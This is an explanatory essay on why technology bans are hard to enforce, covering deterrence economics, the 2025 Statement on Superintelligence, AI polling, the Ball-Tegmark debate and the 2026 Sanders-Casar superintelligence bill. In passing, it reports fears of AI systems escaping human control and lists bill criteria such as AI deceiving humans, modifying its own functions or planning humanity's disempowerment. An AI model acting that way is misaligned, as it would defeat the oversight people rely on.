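# Public opposition to a technology and the difficulty of enforcing a ban

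## From public opposition to a law that is enforced

A technology ban is a law or treaty that forbids people, companies or governments from developing, making or using a technology. Governments have banned crops, drugs, weapons tests and whole classes of weapon. Public opposition often comes first, and it is fairly easy to measure because pollsters only have to ask whether something should exist. A recent example of such opposition is the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks.

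A majority can agree that a technology should not be built even if they have not thought about how to stop it. Enforcing a ban requires a rule that a court can apply, inspectors, instruments that let them find some violations, and a budget, none of which a poll provides.

### From a demand to a penalty

A public demand for a ban first needs a legal definition of what is banned. The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which the states ratified in January 1919, prohibited "intoxicating liquors" but did not define them. Congress defined them that October in the Volstead Act. According to *From Prohibition to Regulation*, a history of American alcohol policy, the act covered any drink with more than 0.5 percent alcohol. The amendment's wording is an outcome definition, which bans a result that people may be able to recognise only once it exists. The 0.5 percent line is a proxy rule,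 a rule on something measurable that stands in for the feared result.

Proxy rules are easier to apply, but they also cover things that worried nobody, such as a drink at 0.6 percent alcohol, and they shift the political dispute to how the proxy is measured. Iceland banned beer in 1915 and kept the ban after it had legalised wine and spirits. *Prohibition of Beer in Iceland* (Gunnlaugsson and Galliher, 1986) describes an attempt in 1953 to get round the ban by redefining alcohol as any drink above 3.5 percent. Opponents noticed that the bill also seemed to change the method of measurement, and that the permitted beer would be nearer 4.4 percent by the traditional method (3.5 percent by weight is about 4.4 percent by volume). Many members of parliament thought this was a trick, and the bill failed.

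Once there is a definition, somebody has to detect violations, attribute each one to a person, company or government that may deny it, and then punish the violator. All of this costs money, and *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) gives the cost as the decisive reason why no society enforces any rule completely. The work falls to a particular agency with its own budget, and Stigler doubted that such agencies had a good way to decide how much enforcement was enough. In fiscal 1966, the US Federal Trade Commission spent about $1.27 million plus overhead to inspect fur and textile labels at 12,625 plants and settle 213 cases. Those figures do not show whether it should have inspected twice as many plants or half as many.

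Even ordinary crime is expensive to pursue. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974) cites an estimate that American authorities in 1965 spent about $2,000 for each person they arrested for one of seven major felonies. The police had much free help with those crimes, because victims report burglaries and, as Stigler notes, owners of valuable property hire their own guards. A banned technology may have no victim until it works, so the authorities would have to find nearly all violations themselves.

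A law is enforceable if the authorities can define violations, detect them, attribute them to someone and punish them, all with the resources they are willing to commit. If they fail at any one of these steps, the law is unenforceable.

### Symbolic, unenforced and unenforceable laws

People may ignore a ban for several reasons, and it matters which one applies. Legislators may have passed it mainly to express disapproval. The authorities may be able to enforce it but prefer not to, or they may be unable to enforce it.

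The sociologist Joseph Gusfield, who studied the American temperance movement, gave the classic account of how a law can serve its supporters even if it doesn't change behaviour. In *Class Politics and Status Politics*, Gusfield (1963) argued that groups fight over prestige as well as money, and that winning a law is one way to gain prestige. A legislative victory honours its supporters and degrades its opponents "whatever its factual consequences". On this view, Prohibition raised the standing of rural, middle-class Protestants as soon as it passed, because it marked their way of life as the respectable one. Gusfield called such laws symbolic, and distinguished them from instrumental laws, which legislators intend to control behaviour.

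In *Symbols and Political Quiescence*, the political scientist Murray Edelman (1960) distinguished people's interest in tangible resources from their interest in symbolic reassurance that a threat is under control. If the reassurance satisfies them, they stop pressing for action. The standard example is American antitrust law, which calmed a public angry about corporate power. Gunnlaugsson and Galliher add that governments almost never used it to control business (an overstatement, given the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911). A campaign for a technology ban may likewise dissolve once the law passes, just when someone needs to press for inspectors and money to enforce it.

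Gusfield drew the line between symbolic and instrumental laws too sharply. Gunnlaugsson and Galliher point out that reassuring an angry public is itself a practical purpose. They also cite Nevada, which at one time had the harshest penalties in the United States for possessing marijuana and almost never applied them. Local observers thought the penalties were meant to show that a state with legal gambling and prostitution still had morals, and so to protect a large economic interest by keeping the federal government away from the casinos. Gusfield also took the fact that a law was obviously unenforced, or even unenforceable, as a sign that it was symbolic, which infers the legislators' motive from the result. A sincere legislature with a bad definition, or no means of detection, would produce the same result.

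The political scientist Alisha Holland distinguishes states that choose not to enforce a law from those that cannot. *Voting for Forbearance* (Holland, 2015) defines forbearance as "intentional and revocable government leniency toward violations of the law". Offenders remain at risk because the state has the capacity to enforce the law and could start doing so at any time. If the state lacks that capacity, Holland calls it weak enforcement. If it gives up its right to punish, it has legalised the conduct.

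Politicians can win elections by choosing not to enforce a law. In a survey experiment in Bogotá, Holland found that 60 percent of poor voters thought a candidate served their interests if the candidate promised not to enforce laws that poor people tend to break, such as those on squatting and street vending. For a candidate who promised to enforce them, the figure was 25 percent. Enforcing these laws takes homes or livelihoods from people who vote. The result probably also applies to a banned product that many small producers already depend on. It is less relevant to a product that only a few large firms could make, because leniency is more likely to come from lobbying in that case.

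It can be hard to tell an unwilling government from an unable one, because a government can understaff an agency and then claim that it lacks the capacity to enforce the law. *Forbearance* (Holland 2016) proposes methods for separating the two. *Understanding Institutional Weakness* (Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo 2019) classifies both as noncompliance, which is reasonable for describing outcomes but hides what a reformer would have to change. The distinction matters because political pressure can end forbearance, whereas money can fix a shortage of inspectors. Neither helps much if no instrument can distinguish the forbidden activity from a permitted one.

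An unenforced law can still be useful. Sunstein (1996), in *On the Expressive Function of Law*, defends using law to make a statement rather than to control behaviour directly, and thinks the case is strongest where the statement is meant to shift social norms. Cooter, in *Expressive Law and Economics*, describes how a law could shift norms even if nobody's values change. Suppose that most people would follow a rule if they expected most others to follow it too. Two situations are then stable, one in which nearly everyone complies and one in which hardly anyone does. Even without police enforcement, a new law can tip a society from low to high compliance by changing what people expect of each other.

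Sunstein grants that much here depends on empirical questions, and adds that legislators should not pass a noble-sounding statement if its consequences are bad. Iceland's ban on beer is one discouraging case. The sponsor of a 1960 bill to legalise beer told parliament that home brewers did not feel they were breaking the law, because the ban did not match their sense of justice. The sponsor was hardly neutral, but the complaint illustrates how an expressive law fails when people do not accept the statement it makes.

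The value of a norm also depends on how many violators a society can tolerate. Streets are much cleaner if 95 percent of people accept a ban on littering, but if 95 percent of the laboratories able to build a dangerous weapon accept a ban on it, the rest may still build it. A norm could help indirectly in the weapon case by making employees more willing to report what they see, but it would then be working through detection and punishment.

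### When breaking a ban does not pay

Becker treated crime as a choice like any other: a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. The idea gives a simple condition for deterrence. Let G be the gain from a violation that nobody detects, L the loss to a violator whom the authorities catch, and p the detection probability, meaning the chance that they find a given violation in time for a response to matter. The violator gains G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so violation does not pay when

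pL ≥ (1 − p)G, or equivalently p ≥ G/(G + L).

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold for a state that is deciding whether to cheat on an arms-control treaty. (At exact equality the violator is indifferent.)

If a violator gains G = 10 when undetected and loses L = 30 when caught, a 25 percent chance of detection (10/40) is enough to deter them. If the gain rises to G = 300 and the penalty stays the same, the threshold rises to 300/330, or about 91 percent. An inspectorate that catches one violation in four would deter the violator who stands to gain 10 but not the one who stands to gain 300, who could expect to come out about 217 ahead. To bring the threshold back down to 25 percent, the authorities would have to raise the loss from 30 to 900.

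The condition rests on several assumptions, and for a valuable technology most of them make enforcement look easier than it is. One is that violators are risk-neutral, meaning they judge a gamble only by its average result. A firm or government that believes it faces ruin if a rival gets the technology first may accept much worse odds. Another is that violators know p. In practice they act on their own guess at it, and people who think themselves clever will guess low.

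The authorities also have to punish the violations they detect. If they punish only half of them and let the other violators keep their gains, the required detection rate in the first example doubles to 50 percent. In the second example, it would have to exceed 100 percent, so no amount of inspection would deter violations.

The timing of detection also matters, because the formula applies only if a violator who is caught loses the prize. If a violator is caught after finishing the work, keeps what it built and faces only a penalty of 30, a prize of 300 is worth taking even when detection is certain. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) models this with a critical time, within which inspectors must find a violation if the agreement is to meet its purpose.

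A larger fine costs the state little, but heavier penalties can fail to deter. Stigler objected that uniformly severe penalties remove the reason to stop at a small offence. If the punishment for stealing $5 is the loss of a hand, a thief may as well take $5,000. As Spengler recounts, the political scientist George Tsebelis showed that a higher penalty need not reduce offending at all once inspectors also respond to incentives. Heavier penalties deter offenders, so inspectors inspect less, and offending rises again.

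Whether a bigger fine reduces cheating depends on what inspectors gain from inspecting. In Avenhaus's model of ticket checks on Munich's public transport, the operator keeps the fines. The share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so a bigger fine reduces cheating. Penalties would not normally fund an agency that enforces a technology ban, so Tsebelis's model, in which a bigger fine does not reduce cheating, is probably closer.

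### Bans between states

Within a country, the government writes the penalty into law and can send police to search a building, but no police force has authority over the countries in an international agreement. Each country has to check that the others are keeping the agreement, which is called verification, and decide for itself what to do about a violation. Countries can share the work of verification through an international body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons are keeping their promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them. But the inspectors visit on terms that states have accepted, and they cannot arrest anybody.

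The typical violation also becomes a covert programme, which is work that a government carries on in secret after renouncing or banning it. The violator controls the borders, secrecy laws and security services, which lowers p. The loss L depends on whether other governments will impose sanctions or go further, despite some harm to themselves. G can be very large, because a weapon is worth most to a state when it is the only one that kept it while its rivals disarmed. All three terms are therefore likely to make deterrence harder than at home. A government that cannot see whether its rival is complying may also start a covert programme as insurance, even if both would have preferred the ban.

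Diplomats have sometimes complained that analysts insult a state by assuming it might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that to show that compliance is a state's best choice, analysts have to work out what it would get by cheating.

If inspectors sometimes make false accusations that harm innocent states, states have less reason to comply, so detection must be more likely to deter violations. In the example with G = 10 and L = 30, suppose that a complying state faces a 20 percent chance of a false accusation that causes it a loss of 10. The probability of detection needed to deter a violation rises from 25 to 30 percent. Stigler made the same point about courts, where convicting innocent people weakens the incentive to obey the law.

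False alarms also harm the inspector, and in Avenhaus's basic model this is enough to rule out full compliance. If the state always complied, inspections would produce only false alarms, so the inspector would do better to stop, and the state would then gain by cheating. The inspector can solve this by publicly committing to inspect every time at a stated level of sensitivity. The state then complies, but only if the inspector accepts a certain rate of false accusations in order to catch real violations. More access would reduce both false alarms and missed violations, but access wide enough to prove compliance can also expose a state's defences, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off.

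## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and the polls behind it

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, launched the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg reported it the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement is a single sentence with a short preamble. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project also has "strong public buy-in".

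The purpose of the statement, according to its preamble, is to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A member of Congress who worries about superintelligence may keep quiet for fear of looking eccentric, and a public list of respectable names reduces that fear. Cooter thought a law could change behaviour by changing what people expect of each other, and the statement is an attempt to do the same before there is a law.

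The list of signatories was designed to be broad. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. About 32,000 people had signed when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the launch in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. By July 2026 the count had reached 71,390, including 5,000 from an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō.

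The statement leaves out most of the details a law would need. It does not specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, how anyone would measure public buy-in, or whether "development" includes research on parts of a superintelligent system. It also does not name anyone to stop a company or government that went ahead.

The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but in the institute's press release, Hardin describes it as outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The difference would matter a great deal in a statute, because an AI could outperform everyone at most cognitive tasks and still fail at some.

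The signatories also read the sentence differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far" and saw no need to reach for it. Russell would presumably lift the prohibition once the safety measures were in place, while Fry might never lift it. The list makes it common knowledge that these people oppose the present course, but it doesn't show that they agree on a policy.

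### The two statements of 2023

The institute had made a more specific demand in March 2023: an immediate pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 33,700 people signed, according to the Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*. That May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and listed the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It asked for no particular action, and the heads of leading AI companies signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

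Mowshowitz places the 2025 statement between the two. It is more prescriptive than a declaration of priorities but would not halt the training of ordinary AI systems. The pause letter was the easiest of the three to turn into a rule because it had a start date, a minimum length and a capability threshold, although somebody would still have had to decide how to measure "more powerful".

Mowshowitz, who declined to sign the pause letter, thinks opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who warns about future AI, as if they had all wanted a pause in 2023. A vague statement is harder to use this way than a specific one like the letter, because there is no date by which it has clearly failed.

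### The institute's own poll

The institute published a poll alongside the statement. The research firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through a panel. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", which is given in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). They were told that companies including Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, that proponents expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks. This briefing made their answers better informed but less typical of what people think without one.

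Thirty percent of poll respondents said that superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34 percent would allow it only after someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Supporters in the poll are thus divided in the same way as the statement's signatories, with about half wanting a permanent ban and half a conditional one. The combined 64 percent covers only the first of the statement's two conditions, because neither answer mentions public buy-in.

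The other well-known number from this poll is weaker. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5 percent support the "status quo of fast, unregulated development", but this counts only people who wanted development "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette's category for people who accept continued development under current conditions also includes those who would leave the matter to normal business processes, and it comes to 16 percent. Another 16 percent were ambiguous.

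Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have counted everyone except the 5 percent as opponents of a race, including the ambiguous respondents and those who would leave development to business.

The result also depends on whether people have to pick one answer. In another part of the survey, respondents could support or oppose each of several approaches separately. Of the 15 percent of respondents who knew least about AI's current abilities, 39 percent supported unrestricted development. Those supporters alone make up nearly 6 percent of all respondents, more than the 5 percent who chose the fastest option when they could pick only one.

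In the same list, 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 percent supported an immediate pause until developers could prove the technology safe. Oddly, more respondents supported regulating AI "like software" than supported the pause, even though companies can usually release software without anyone's approval. Many respondents must have supported approaches that a government could not adopt together. The poll is decent evidence that most Americans want caution, but we can learn little from it about which law they want.

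### Polls on bans and on the pace of AI

A second poll asked about an actual proposal. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development temporarily, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. The following week, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress published a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters on the proposal. Common Dreams reports that 68 percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it, with support at 72 percent among Democrats, 70 percent among independents and 63 percent among Republicans.

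As Common Dreams describes the question, it combined the temporary pause with the permanent ban, and respondents could not choose only one. People who wanted a pause to give regulators time may well have accepted the ban too, so 68 percent is probably too high an estimate of support for the ban alone.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published nine days after those results, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. This is compatible with wide support for a ban on superintelligence, because CBS News asked about AI in general. Bryson Gillette similarly found that only 17 percent said "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals, should never be developed, compared with 30 percent for superhuman AI. Support for a ban therefore depends on whether people think they might use the banned technology.

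Pollsters without a stake in the matter have mostly asked about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll for which the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. Of these, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast in the United States (76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans), 27 percent said the pace was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow.

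Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a survey from that February which let people answer "not sure". Sixteen percent did, but 63 percent still said "too quickly". Fewer people than in the AP-NORC poll thought the pace was right (19 percent) or too slow (2 percent). If the two polls are comparable, people with no firm view mostly say the pace is right or too slow when they have to choose, and a majority is worried even when they don't have to. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, covered in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), 71 percent said AI was moving too fast.

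General attitudes to AI are also negative, and here the wording of the question has a clearer effect. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys for Our World in Data and found more negative than positive views in every one. Roser excluded opt-in polls, which anyone can join, because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3 percent agreed.

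The share of people who view AI positively can depend on the question. In Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,397 adults in March and asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, with no middle answer. In that poll, 55 percent said more harm and 34 percent said more good.

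The direction of change depends less on such choices. In Pew's polls, concerned people outnumbered excited people by about two to one in 2021 and now outnumber them by more than five to one, though the 2021 question included a short definition of AI that Pew later dropped.

None of the five surveys asked about a ban. The two polls that came closest came from the institute campaigning for one and from a progressive firm, so there is a good case for a neutral pollster to repeat the question, asking about a pause and a ban separately.

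### Questions that name a cost or a rival

A ban on superintelligence could mean giving up useful technology and perhaps letting another country get ahead. A few pollsters have mentioned such drawbacks in their questions. The campaign group Demand Progress commissioned one poll, reported in *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025). University researchers ran another, reported in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). Fox News commissioned two more, reported in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) and Fox News (2026).

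| Poll | What the question put to people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress, September 2025 | Companies should prove their systems safe before release | 79% agree |
| Demand Progress, September 2025 | More government oversight of AI companies, even if AI progress is slower | 57% agree |
| Balara, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
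| Fox News, May 2026 | Coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, or act independently | 51% coordinate, 49% act independently |
| Rutgers, August 2026 | Strict regulation because of the risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% strict, 25% minimal |

In the Demand Progress poll, support was 22 points lower on the question that mentioned slower progress. That mention may explain some of the gap, but "government oversight" is also a less attractive phrase than "prove their systems are safe". Demand Progress cites a Gallup poll in which 80 percent wanted the government to put AI safety first even if development slowed, so mentioning delay does not always reduce support.

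Mentioning China seems to have reduced support very little in the December poll. But the choice was easy because respondents didn't have to accept that caution might put China ahead. Other results suggest that people do care about competition with other countries. In the institute's own survey, 59 percent called it a good reason to develop superhuman AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half thought the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

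The May result is the most awkward for supporters of a ban. About 6 in 10 Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries, while about 6 in 10 Republicans wanted to act independently. Data for Progress found support for the Sanders-Casar bill in both parties, but the bill depends on the international agreements it directs the government to seek, because a ban in one country would not stop superintelligence elsewhere.

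These polls differed in sample and date as well as wording, so wording alone may not explain the differences in their results. A survey experiment would isolate its effect by giving random halves of the same sample different versions of a question. The most useful version would describe enforcement, for instance by asking whether people would still want a ban if it meant foreign inspectors in American data centres, or if China refused to sign. None of the results above shows whether a majority would still support a ban when asked such a question.

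### Intensity and votes

A majority may hold an opinion without holding it strongly. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser counts 73 percent of respondents as concerned, but only about half of those (38 percent of all respondents) were very concerned, and the rest were somewhat concerned. In an Ipsos survey that October, 17 percent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 percent called it "extremely good". Committed opponents therefore far outnumber committed enthusiasts but are far from a majority.

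Strong concern is also more partisan than general support for caution. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats consider AI's risks very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. This 24-point gap is well over twice the partisan gap in support for the Sanders-Casar bill.

People can favour regulating something they seldom worry about. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities estimated that 70 percent of US adults wanted AI regulated the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, while 72 percent worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. Worry has probably grown since then. Rutgers found that half of Americans said they were worried about AI in August 2026, and that the share who were angry had risen from 19 to 30 percent since late 2024. But Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000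 Hours that AI was not at the front of most people's minds, and that around a fifth answered "not sure" to some questions.

Politicians have so far treated a ban as a minor issue in elections. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that likely Democratic presidential candidates avoided the idea of pausing AI, which the pollster Adam Carlson called "a big strategic error". Candidates from both parties in the 2026 midterms were quicker to support a pause on new data centres, each of which has a specific site, neighbours and electricity costs. In a Fox News poll, 70 percent of voters opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

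When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described its support in Congress as unclear. Labow reports that 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 percent preferred the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans, so a voter who wants a ban may not know which party to vote for.

The public also doubts that the government will act. In a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac (2026), 74 percent said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 13 percent said it was. Two months later, 67 percent told CBS News (2026) that the federal government probably or certainly would not ensure that AI was used appropriately. Even in the institute's poll, 67 percent expected superhuman AI to be developed, and 23 percent expected something to prevent it. Edelman thought a symbolic law could satisfy broad, moderate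 concern of this kind.

### The argument over the missing plan

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called the statement counterproductive and silly. Mowshowitz's account of the exchange that followed includes most of the main replies. Ball's first objection was that the statement is pleasant to sign only because it does not describe how a prohibition would work. He argued that somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible unless there was global coordination, and that such coordination would require an organisation with essentially unchecked power, which he thought would be worse.

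Mowshowitz answered that if those were the only two choices, Ball was in effect choosing to build superintelligence at the first opportunity, which is also an unappealing policy to sign. He also denied that they were the only choices, but did not describe another in any detail.

Existing bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency fall in between, and their power is not unchecked. But an inspectorate with limited rights will miss some violations. Ball is right if a single hidden project would be enough to cause a catastrophe and only a very intrusive body could find it. If such a project needs equipment that is hard to hide, a weaker body might suffice. The statement's supporters would have to show separately that it does need such equipment, because the statement is only a sentence about aims.

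Ball's second objection was to the condition for lifting the ban, "until proven safe", because Ball did not see how research could continue under such a rule. Ball said there would have been no reason to respond if the statement had simply opposed superintelligence for ever. The objection surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement and had assumed the clause was there to win over people like Ball.

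Ball expanded on this later in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate that Shapira moderated. He argued that to learn whether a superintelligent system is safe, developers have to build at least large parts of it and test them under constraint. Under a ban, he said, only a specially approved group could do that work, and it would hold a monopoly or become a "global governmental cartel".

Mowshowitz concedes that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. That makes the condition less absurd, but scientists would still have to agree before anyone had run the most informative tests. Whether they could agree depends on how much they can learn about stronger systems from weaker ones. A consensus could form without anyone building a superintelligence if the safety methods that work on today's AI keep working as it improves.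 If those methods stop working at some point, Ball's approved group may be unavoidable, and the choice is then between one supervised project and several competing ones.

The defenders mainly argued that people can properly state a shared aim before they know how to achieve it. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that once it is common knowledge that many people care, they can work out specific plans. He also questioned Ball's assumptions about what the plan would look like, and asked why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark gave the example of child labour, which people were right to want banned before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

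Ball granted that a comparison with the abolition of slavery made some sense, but replied to Tegmark that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Ball added that the two disagreed about the nature of intelligence and superintelligence, and that incremental, practical work was a better use of effort. Mowshowitz agreed that child labour was the easier case but doubted that this mattered, since the principle was the same.

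The history of child labour supports both Tegmark and Ball. Britain barred cotton mills from employing children under nine in 1819, but mill owners widely ignored the rules, and Parliament did not create a professional factory inspectorate until 1833. As Tegmark says, the moral demand came before the definition and the inspectors. But the campaigners could wait, because an inspector can see a child at a loom, and each child removed from a mill was a gain even while others stayed. A ban on superintelligence could fail completely with its first undetected violation. Tegmark's analogy shows that a demand without a plan can be reasonable, but Ball's answer is a good reason to doubt that there would be fourteen years to develop one.

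Ball's third objection was that a law would have to define superintelligence, and that any definition would cover things people want. In the debate, Ball imagined a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, sped up several sciences and become better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. Ball expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it inherently dangerous, but it could easily fall under a ban. Ball suspected that in practice regulators would allow the next model and forbid the one after that as too frightening.

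Tegmark responded by dropping the definition. Under his proposal, companies would have to convince an "FDA for AI", with evidence, that a powerful system would not help terrorists make biological weapons, for example, or overthrow the government. The regulator would specify which harms society would not accept. Tegmark cited the rule that a company must calculate a reactor's risk of meltdown at less than one in 10,000 years before building it.

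Tegmark also cited thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He put the toll at over 100,000 American babies, which is far too high. The usual estimate is about 10,000 babies worldwide. Very few were in the United States because an FDA reviewer had refused to approve the drug, which supports Tegmark's point better than his figure does.

Ball replied that this was a licensing regime instead of a ban and would be hard to run. Aviation regulators check specific claims about parts, such as whether a turbine blade meets a technical standard, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. Nobody yet knows what the equivalent claims would be for a system that can do almost anything. The regulator's remit would therefore tend to grow, and industries that feared competition could use the regulator to block AI that threatened jobs. Ball accepted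 that lawsuits after the event cannot deal with the largest disasters, because the damage would exceed what any company could pay.

By this stage Tegmark had shown that the demand could lead to a familiar kind of domestic law, and had answered the complaint that nobody could draft one. But the law no longer resembled the prohibition in the statement, so neither the signatures nor the polls on a ban can count directly as support for it. The institute's poll did find high support for regulating AI like pharmaceuticals.

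Licensing also works best on developers who want to sell something. A drug company must go to the FDA before it can legally market a drug, so the agency seldom has to search for secret drugs. A government that wanted superintelligence for its own use would have no reason to apply. A check before release would also come too late if the danger began during training.

Ball's suggestion in the debate to put rules at physical chokepoints is more relevant to such cases. Because "bits" are very hard to regulate, Ball preferred rules such as requiring companies that synthesise DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Ball meant this as an alternative to regulating AI models, but the chips that train them are physical too, and a draft treaty against superintelligence relies on finding those chips.

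## The 2026 bills to ban superintelligence and stop data centres

In 2026 legislators tried three times to write the kind of law that Ball thought nobody could write well. In March Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run AI systems. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament to ban superintelligence, and Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced another in Congress. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked the September bills to growing fears that powerful systems were escaping human control.

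### What the Sanders-Casar bill would do

The sponsors published a summary of their bill on 3 September and introduced the full text on 23 September, changing the definition of superintelligence. The summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The introduced bill covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). This test is harder to meet because a system must exceed human performance, not only match it, and must do so in "most" domains or tasks instead of "a broad range".

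A system can also count as superintelligent because of the harm it could do. In the summary, this second definition covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The introduced version adds the destruction of humanity, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

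The bill would also ban systems that fall well short of either definition. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of these traits, and deployment includes use inside the company that built it.

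As well as the permanent ban, the bill includes a temporary pause on "advanced" AI, which its section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. An administration could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts vacant, or shorten it by hiring quickly and writing weak rules.

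After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it. The department, advised by a board of outside experts, would monitor the most capable systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

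People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning the government would force them to dissolve. American companies normally get their charters from a state such as Delaware, but the federal government could presumably revoke the new federal charter itself.

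That penalty is so severe that prosecutors might hesitate to use it. A criminal case destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, and its roughly 28,000 American employees had to look for other work. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Federal prosecutors then relied more on settlements that kept large companies in business. They would have similar reasons to spare a company whose software runs hospitals and banks.

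The bill's last main clause makes it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. Some opponents, including people in the technology industry, told Casar that a mandatory pause at home should wait for such an agreement. Sanders compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison is fair politically, since the two governments were bitter rivals, but Reagan and Gorbachev were bargaining over missiles that inspectors could count. Donald Trump, the current president, is also reluctant to negotiate. In the week the bill was introduced, he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

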